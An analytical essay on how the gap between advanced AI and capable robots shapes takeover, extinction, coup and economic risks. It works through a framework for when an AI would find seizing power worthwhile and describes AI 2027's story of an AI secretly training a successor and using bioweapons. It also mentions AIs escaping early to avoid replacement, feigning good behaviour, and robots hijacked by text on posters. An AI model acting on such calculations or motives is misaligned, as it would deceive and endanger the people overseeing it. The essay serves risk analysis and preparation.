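Both estimates depend on how much of today's economy the AI would keep. It could close most of the mines and make fewer kinds of chip, and it would need the industries that supply hospitals or supermarkets only to support its workers. Lee's count seems to assume an economy about as varied as today's. But a simpler economy would produce less, so an AI that reduced its need for people this way might have to run fewer copies of itself.

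Cotra wants someone to map the whole industry, recording what people and machines do at each step, and to update the map every year. The first questions would include how automated TSMC and its power supply are now. If she is right, robots should take over more of the steps in the next few years. She would count either specialised machines or humanoids as progress towards self-sufficiency, but for Lee the kind of robot matters. He would take rapid progress in specialised machines, with few humanoids, as a sign that people will remain essential. If humanoids could fill a growing share of jobs, he thinks they might be able to do all of them after a decade or so.

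Her map would be a better test than a count of humanoids, because it would show directly whether the last few workers at each step were leaving. The count could rise quickly while all the humanoids did the same easy jobs.

The robot software that Cotra also watches is still improving. In June, Clark (2026) described ENPIRE in *Import AI 463*. ENPIRE is NVIDIA software that lets physical robots run the same cycle of autonomous experiments as software agents, and Clark calls it a crude form of self-improvement. It is evidence that robots can do some of their practice on their own, which would help with a shortage of data but would not keep their fingers from wearing out.

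### Could AI skip ordinary robots?

Lee and Cotra mostly argued about robots made of metal and plastic. Cotra also considers a second route, in which superintelligent AI directs people and robots in biology laboratories to create microscopic machines that copy themselves. In her January post, she imagines AI eventually running inside such machines, which would resemble bacteria and reproduce within hours from common elements such as carbon and oxygen. She thinks it is hard to justify giving this route a very low probability. Lee thinks a new approach of this kind could take decades to develop.

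Turchin explains why arguments that AI could kill everyone rely so heavily on nanotechnology. If an AI builds ordinary robots, people can see the factories and attack them. If it can't replace human workers, it depends on them for electricity. It also runs in a few data centres, which people can bomb or switch off. Molecular machines would solve all these problems if they worked as their advocates hope. They could multiply unseen, and the first ones could be ready within weeks of an order for the right DNA. They could also do the AI's computing, so it would no longer need the data centres.

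The Nobel laureate chemist Richard Smalley argued in the early 2000s that a device for placing atoms one at a time could not work as its advocates imagined. Its "fingers" would be made of atoms, so they would be too thick to fit around the target and would stick to whatever they held. Eric Drexler, who had popularised molecular manufacturing, answered that his designs had no such fingers. They would hold reactive molecules in the right position, much as enzymes do. Smalley replied that enzymes work in water, and that living things can't make silicon crystals or steel.

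Living cells are full of molecular machines, so Smalley's objection doesn't rule them all out, but his last point matters a great deal for self-sufficiency. An engineered organism might produce fuel, building materials or a disease, but none of these is a computer chip. Turchin likewise assumes that an AI's computing couldn't move into living tissue. If that assumption is right, an AI that relied on biology would still need a chip industry or an entirely new kind of computer.

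Brooks lists molecular machines among technologies that drew great excitement and then faded, and recalls a clothing company that advertised the nanotechnology in its trousers. This history is a fair reason to distrust confident predictions of when molecular machines will arrive, but it is weak evidence about what a much better chemist could do, because people stop funding many projects that are difficult but possible.

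Turchin thinks much of the scepticism about AI risk comes from combining doubts about superintelligence with doubts about nanotechnology, so he asks what could happen if neither were possible.

In his scenario, an AI first gains power in one country through human figureheads, for instance by secretly advising a leader. It then builds a robot economy there, much of it underground, in which robots make more robots. Finally, it attacks the rest of the world with biological weapons, nuclear weapons and drones. The humanoids in this scenario mostly operate machinery that people used to operate, rather than serving as soldiers.

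The second step is the weakest. Turchin suggests that it might take around a year, with chip factories as the main difficulty, but a single chip factory now takes three to five years to build. He also says that the robot economy would have to grow to about the size of the whole world's. A country with 2% of world output would have to double its output between five and six times, which would take more than five years even at one doubling a year. Trading partners and anyone watching by satellite would have all that time to notice, and Turchin concedes that hiding the growth could be difficult.

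His broader point still holds despite these problems. To rule a world without people, an AI would need infrastructure that works without them, and any technology that provides it would be enough. The AI may also not need the secrecy that makes his version so hard to believe. If Cotra is right about the incentives, companies will build the robots, mines and chip factories openly, because each step makes money.

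## How the expected gap changes each risk scenario

Some AI catastrophes depend heavily on how soon capable robots arrive, and others hardly at all.

The table compares six scenarios under the assumption that AI masters remote work on the same date in every column and only the arrival date of capable robots changes.

| Scenario | Does it need robots? | Long lag | Short lag | Robots first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
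| Large cyberattack | No | Likelihood and date hardly change; people can still run plants by hand afterwards | Likelihood hardly changes; recovery gets harder as machines replace staff | Worst damage, since attackers can hijack robots too; smaller attacks may give warning |
| Takeover that keeps people alive | No, but they make it secure | Somewhat less likely to last; few visible signs | More likely to last; people lose their leverage within years | Most likely to last; could closely follow advanced AI |
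| Human extinction | Yes, if the AI wants to survive | Much less likely at first; could come a decade or more after a takeover | More likely; could come within years; factories are visible | Could come soonest, with the least warning |
| Seizure of power by a small group | Military machines, for a coup by force | Less likely by force, because troops can refuse; political routes stay open | More likely; laws may still assume human soldiers | Could come before advanced AI; the automated forces are visible |
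| Loss of work and political influence | Yes, for physical work | Desk workers lose first; manual workers keep some leverage for years | Both groups lose within a few years | Manual workers lose first |
| One state outproducing all others | Yes | Later; rivals have time to catch up in AI | Sooner; the leader in AI may keep its lead | Growth may start under human managers and show up in trade figures |

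### Where robots make little difference

Robots hardly affect when a large cyberattack happens, since that depends on how well AI can break into computers, but they do affect the recovery. Alt, Burns-Mill and Nelson, who are starting a laboratory for robot safety, point out that people lose their practical understanding of a process once machines take it over. If capable robots arrive long after advanced AI, a waterworks will still have staff who know which valves to turn by hand when the attack comes. After ten years of robot maintenance, it may have no such staff, and the same attack could leave a city without water for much longer.

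An AI could take over without robots if it kept people alive, because it could work through persuasion, money and computer networks. But it would depend on people for physical work, and they could stop doing it. They would therefore have a chance to reverse the takeover until robots could replace them, which would take years if robots lag far behind AI but not if the lag is short.

A long lag between advanced AI and capable robots protects humanity from extinction much better than it protects any particular country from mass death, because an AI that needs human workers may not need all of them. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), a podcast interview, the forecaster Eli Lifland recalls a scenario in which an AI releases a biological weapon and gives the vaccine only to countries that agree to help it. Enough people would survive to run the power stations, and they would have a strong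 reason to obey.

### When seizing power looks worthwhile

An AI that could take control might still decide against it. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith sets out what the decision would depend on in *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking*. The AI has to be able to make plans and carry them out. It has to want some outcome in the world, and to care about a period long enough for a takeover to succeed and pay off. Whether the attempt looks worthwhile then depends on five things:

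- B, the value to the AI of its best option that doesn't involve a takeover
- V, the value to it of the world it would control afterwards
- D, how much it dislikes what it would have to do on the way, such as lying or killing
- p, the chance of success as the AI sees it
- F, the value to it of a world in which it tried and failed

Carlsmith assumes, for simplicity, that the AI weighs these roughly as an expected value. It would then try if

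p × (V − D) + (1 − p) × F > B

Suppose B is 50, V is 100, D is 10 and F is 0. The AI would need a chance of success above 50 ÷ 90, or about 56%, for the attempt to be worthwhile. Carlsmith notes that V depends on the condition of the world the AI would win, and compares a damaging takeover to conquering a country by destroying its people and infrastructure. An AI that killed the engineers who keep its computers running would likewise damage what it was trying to win. If that lowered V to 55, the attempt wouldn't be worthwhile even if success were certain.

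A long lag therefore lowers V for plans that kill most people, but hardly lowers it for plans that leave people alive and working. The lag may also raise B, because people have something to trade for AI's cooperation while it needs them for repairs and new chips. Carlsmith suggests trying to make the peaceful option more satisfying to AI. People's bargaining position weakens as robots spread.

The AI could also wait, which is the better choice if capable robots are two years away and people trust it more each month. But an AI can't count on waiting if it expects its developer to replace it with a successor that has different aims, and Lifland thinks this may be the strongest case for escaping early. With a fifteen-year lag, the developer might replace the AI many times before the robots arrived. A long lag could therefore lead to more early attempts, which would probably fail but would at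 least warn people.

Carlsmith's main criticism of the classic argument for AI risk, made by Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, is that it assumes an AI that could take over very easily and in many different ways. Such an AI can ignore the consequences of failure and avoid any method it dislikes. If capable robots arrive long after advanced AI, the AI can't at first use methods that need them, so people have fewer methods to guard against.

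An AI would risk little by trying some of those that remain. A commenter on *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* wrote that violent and unlawful takeovers aren't the only ones to worry about, and gave persuasion as an example. Suppose an AI quietly tries to gain influence by giving good advice, which requires no robots. It does nothing it dislikes, so D is 0, and if it fails it is almost as well off as before, so F is 45. With V and B unchanged, a 10% chance of success is enough to make the attempt worthwhile.

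### Ten per cent by 2036

Take a 10% chance that, by 2036, an AI exists that is able and inclined to seize control, through people and networks if it has no robots. This number is only an illustration. Cotra gives about a 50% chance of self-sufficient AI within ten years. Lee gives less than 10% within twenty years, so 5% within ten is probably high for him. The simplest calculation multiplies the chances:

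with Cotra's forecast: 10% × 50% = 5%

with Lee's forecast: 10% × 5% = 0.5%

The chance that an AI could seize control by 2036 and also survive without people is 5% under the first forecast and 0.5% under the second. The chance of a takeover that keeps people alive is 10% under both, because it doesn't require the AI to be self-sufficient.

As with RAND's four conditions for extinction, simply multiplying the two forecasts is misleading because the developments are connected. An AI capable of taking over a country would probably also be very good at designing robots, running factories and learning from few examples, all of which shorten the lag. Self-sufficiency is therefore more likely if such an AI exists than it is overall. The table shows the results of keeping both overall forecasts but allowing for this connection.

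| | Cotra's forecast | Lee's forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of self-sufficient AI by 2036 | 50% | 5% |
| The same chance if the dangerous AI exists (assumed) | 80% | 30% |
| Chance of both | 8% | 3% |
| Highest possible chance of both | 10% | 5% |

Lee's figure is now six times the simple product, although his overall forecast hasn't changed. The last row shows the smaller of the two starting chances, because two events can't happen together more often than the less likely one happens.

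The deadline also distorts the comparison. An AI that seized control in 2035 without being self-sufficient could have people build robots for the next twenty years, and the danger of extinction would grow as they built more. A long lag only delays that danger unless people regain control in the meantime.

Other considerations lower the figures. Lee doubts that an AI could take control from people who resisted, so he might well reject the 10%. And an AI that could survive without people wouldn't necessarily kill them. Lifland told AXRP that he puts the chance of that below 50%, because keeping people alive would take very few of a powerful AI's resources.

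### Control goes first and the robots follow

In the best-known detailed scenario of AI takeover, people lose control before the AI has many robots. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, and its Chinese rival to two alternative endings. In the worse one, OpenBrain's AI secretly trains its successor to serve its own aims, and officials come to rely on the successor's advice. December 2027 is probably the last month in this ending when people have any real chance of controlling their future. The AI could attempt an open coup then, but people could still switch it off, so it keeps gaining influence instead.

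In this scenario, the robots arrive in 2028. America and China set up special zones exempt from ordinary regulations, where people who have lost their jobs build factories, with the AI instructing them through phones and augmented-reality glasses. By the end of the year, the zones make a million robots a month. Without outside trade, this robot economy would double in about a year. In mid-2030, the AI kills nearly everyone with biological weapons and uses drones to hunt down the survivors.

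#### What the build-out assumes

The United States makes about a million cars a month, so in the other ending, converting a tenth of its car factories might yield 100,000 robots a month. In that ending, AI surpasses top experts at nearly every mental task in February 2028, and new robots match human dexterity for most kinds of movement by May, a lag of about three months.

Such a short lag requires AI to learn physical skills extremely quickly. Daniel Kokotajlo, the scenario's lead author, argued in an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers non-profit, that a superintelligence would by definition learn from as little data as a person does. If so, the shortage of robot data would not hold it back, but it would still need durable robot hands.

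In the scenario, factories also convert about five times as fast as they did in the Second World War. Kokotajlo argues that the best industrialists seem to build much faster than ordinary managers, so human managers are probably not near any limit. He reasons that if Elon Musk is twice as fast as other leading industrialists, a superintelligence should be at least twice as fast as Musk. But a gap between managers shows only that management was holding back the slower projects. Once management is excellent, the time it takes to make a gearbox or install a press matters more, and better instructions shorten that time less.

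Denain and Rivière thought factories could plausibly make 5 to 15 million humanoids a year three years after a surge in demand. The scenario's million robots a month, or 12 million a year, is within that range, and many of them are vehicles or fixed machines, which are easier to make than humanoids. The speed is more surprising than the number, because the scenario reaches that rate in about one year.

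#### Which outcomes would survive a long lag

If capable robots took fifteen years instead of three months, OpenBrain could still lose control of its AI in December 2027. But the 2030 extinction in AI 2027 couldn't happen as described, because nobody would be left to run the power stations. Lifland told AXRP that the AI waits mainly to be sure its industry can run without people, though he added that he and his coauthors hadn't thought much about the exact timing. With a long delay, the AI would have to rule people for many years, and something could go wrong for it in that time.

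A long lag might also weaken the AI's hold on government. In the story, generals give AI more military authority because they fear new Chinese drones and robots. Without those weapons, they would have less reason to do so, though they would still find it hard to refuse an AI that excelled at intelligence and strategy.

The authors' later revisions are mostly about software. According to Lifland, Kokotajlo's median date for AI that matches top experts at virtually all mental work moved from 2028 to about 2030 after publication. Kokotajlo then moved a nearer milestone, the point at which an AI company would rather lose its human programmers than its AI ones, to an earlier date, from late 2029 to mid-2028, according to AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) estimated that AI was progressing at 70–90% of the scenario's pace. If robots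 were delayed as much as software, a 75% pace would push the million robots a month from the end of 2028 to early 2030.

Nothing in the software record shows that they would be. The August update also reported that China apparently hadn't merged its AI companies or given computing power the priority that the scenario expected by mid-2026. This miss matters more for the robots than for the software, because the robot zones depend on an intense race between the US and China.

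### Time to prepare, and false comfort

During a long lag, AI would still depend on people, who could test AI systems, improve their security, and shut down data centres if necessary. The lag is an advantage if people use it to take these steps.

Clumsy robots could also make people complacent. People who picture an AI takeover as an army of machines may see a humanoid robot struggling with a towel and conclude that the danger is distant. In a scenario by Kokotajlo and colleagues, people who warned about AI lose credibility as one predicted disaster after another fails to occur, and public trust grows with each week without a disaster. An AI that needs people has a strong reason to behave well in public, so its good behaviour would be poor evidence of its aims, especially if it were also gaining influence over governments.

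If the lag is short, people have less time but may get a clearer signal, because new mines, power stations and robot factories are hard to hide. However, probably no one would treat them as a warning, because they would look like an economic boom.

### Coups without soldiers

A military coup normally succeeds only if thousands of soldiers cooperate or at least stand aside. Alt and colleagues argue that in a sufficiently automated army only a few senior people would need to agree. If each person whose support is essential independently had a 50% chance of agreeing, the chance that all of them agree would be about 1 in 1,000 for ten people and 1 in 4 for two. Real plotters choose their allies, so the numbers would differ, but a coup is still easier when fewer people can refuse.

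Kokotajlo and colleagues describe two ways someone could gain control of such forces. An executive or security team at an AI company could secretly train AI systems to be loyal to them and to pass that loyalty on to the next generation. Or a president could openly claim command of military AI as commander-in-chief, and the AI might obey if its developers had trained it to follow orders without much regard for the law.

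Armies could automate much of their fighting long before robots can do most physical work, because drones don't need general-purpose abilities. Stanford Emerging Technology Review's *Robotics* (2026) reports that cheap autonomous machines that can cope with poor communications are already transforming important aspects of warfare. The robotics lag is therefore a poor guide to when the risk from automated warfare begins.

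The gap matters more after the first day of a coup. If capable robots arrive long after advanced AI, the plotters will still need people to guard buildings, search houses, move supplies and repair drones, and those people can refuse. But mechanics are a weaker check than soldiers, because the plotters may have won before the mechanics learn what is happening.

A long lag does even less to stop a leader who seizes power politically, by replacing officials with loyal AI and denying rivals equally good advice. Kokotajlo and colleagues suggest safeguards, including testing whether military AI would help with a coup, training it to obey the law, and giving many people access to powerful advice. They also suggest that AI could leave unclear constitutional crises to the human military, but this works only as long as a human military exists.

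### Taxpayers, workers and voters

Binder extends the argument from soldiers to citizens in general. Governments have always needed their citizens to pay taxes and fight, and he thinks this need has kept rulers accountable. Rulers who live on oil revenue can ignore their people, and often do. If machines did all the work and fighting, he warns, the rulers of any state could do the same.

Oil doesn't always have this effect. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one. Pensioners also keep their political influence after they stop working. These examples show that laws and voting can protect people whose labour the state doesn't need. But Norway still needs workers, and pensioners live among people who are still working, so neither example shows what would happen if a government needed almost nobody. Norway's history does suggest that rules made before the money arrives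 have a better chance of surviving.

The lag between advanced AI and capable robots affects how much time there is to respond before workers lose their bargaining power. During the lag, a government could raise most of its revenue from AI companies but still need people to repair power lines, and those people could strike. Former office workers competing for the same jobs would weaken their position. If the lag is short, office workers and manual workers would lose their bargaining power at almost the same time, perhaps between two elections.

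Alt and colleagues expect robots to concentrate wealth more than software does, because a robot fleet also needs factories, suppliers and repair centres, which favours very large companies. The people still in work might do whatever the machines couldn't yet manage, at a pace set by the machines. A long lag would prolong this stage. They also think it would be hard to reverse, since cities redesigned around robots could be as hard to change back as cities built around cars.

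Delaying superintelligence wouldn't prevent this loss of work. In July, the AI Futures Project, which wrote the 2027 scenario, published *AI 2040*, a plan for America and China to hold back superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The plan is a recommendation, not a prediction. Even under this plan, only 8% of Americans would have paid work by the mid-2030s, according to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*.

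Economists expect much less disruption. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, the average economist gave a 61% chance to moderate or rapid AI progress. In the rapid scenario, robots do nearly all household and industrial tasks faster than people. Yet the economists' forecasts for 2030 and 2050 mostly follow existing trends, apart from an unusually low labour force participation rate of 58%. These forecasts average over slow and fast progress, so they can look ordinary even if some possible futures are extreme. They are still evidence that economists don't see mass unemployment as the natural result of advanced AI.

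### Which state would grow fastest

A state with an automated economy could also outgrow its rivals. Binder points out that if output doubles every year, a two-year head start means four times the production. The advantage is smaller at first, because energy output takes 4.3 years to double in his model of the transition. At that rate, a two-year lead means only about 40% more energy (2^(2/4.3) ≈ 1.4).

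The lag could decide which country gets a head start. If it is short, the country with the best AI may be able to turn its lead into factories before anyone catches up. If it is ten years, rivals will probably have comparable AI by the time robots are ready, giving the advantage to the country with the most factories and suppliers. China makes nearly all of today's humanoids, so a long lag seems to favour it.

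Tom Davidson and Will MacAskill similarly ask, in Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?*, whether authoritarian states could lose the race to advanced AI but win the industrial one. One plausible advantage is that such a state can hold down consumption, which leaves more to invest. In Binder's calculations, an economy that invests everything doubles about once a year, and one that invests half doubles every 20 months. After five years, the first is about 32 times its original size and the second about 8 times.

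Central planning might waste part of this advantage. A commenter on the Forethought discussion argued that a superintelligence could probably work out how to use resources without prices, but might still need them to learn what people want and what they would accept in exchange. This is a good objection for an economy that serves consumers, but it has less force when most output is steel, robots and power stations, and the planner already knows what it wants. Democracies could also copy the main advantages by relaxing rules in special zones and offering investors large profits.

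Higher output alone wouldn't give a state control over the others. A country with a tenth of its rival's factories can still deter an attack if its nuclear weapons would survive a first strike. Kokotajlo and colleagues imagine a few thousand undersea drones following enemy submarines to remove that deterrent. A state that expected to lose its deterrent this way might attack before the drones were ready, so rapid growth could lead to war even if the leading country had no plans for conquest.

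Binder doubts that regulation could stop the build-out for long, because a country that refused robots would fall behind one that allowed them. An agreement would have to cover every country able to import or build the machines. That would be very difficult, but a long lag would leave more time to negotiate, and governments could enforce the rules through the few companies able to make advanced chips.

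### If robots come first

Slow progress in AI is reassuring for anyone worried about superintelligence, but it gives robots more time to spread. Denain and Rivière extend current production trends to 2031 and get a world with about 312 million drones, 593 million wheeled robots and 24 million four-legged ones. They find these figures plausible if current trials in delivery, logistics and surveillance succeed. Many of these machines could carry a weapon or a camera, though most couldn't do much manual work.

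People could misuse capable robots long before AI had aims of its own. Alt and colleagues describe trials in which text on posters and bags got real robots to ignore their safety instructions, and this worked in different lighting and from different angles. Existing safety standards mostly deal with dangerous collisions, so they don't cover a robot that gently hands a knife to a toddler.

Robots are also harder to withdraw than software. A company can replace a faulty chatbot on its own servers within hours, but it might have to send technicians to thousands of homes and warehouses to disable a robot fleet. It could avoid the visits by keeping every robot connected to the internet, but an attacker could then use the same connection.

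If AI became far more capable after robots were already widespread, it could skip much of the slow construction that a long lag in robotics would require. A world without people might then be almost as useful to it as a world with them, which would remove the deterrent in Carlsmith's framework. A few million general-purpose robots would help it more than hundreds of millions of drones and robot vacuum cleaners.

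If capable robots arrived years before superintelligence, accidents and hijackings in that time could lead people to develop better standards, local controls and separate networks for different fleets. They would not have time to develop any of these if the gap were only months. Robots might also bring superintelligence sooner, since Alt and colleagues think training on physical tasks could cause a jump in a model's general abilities.
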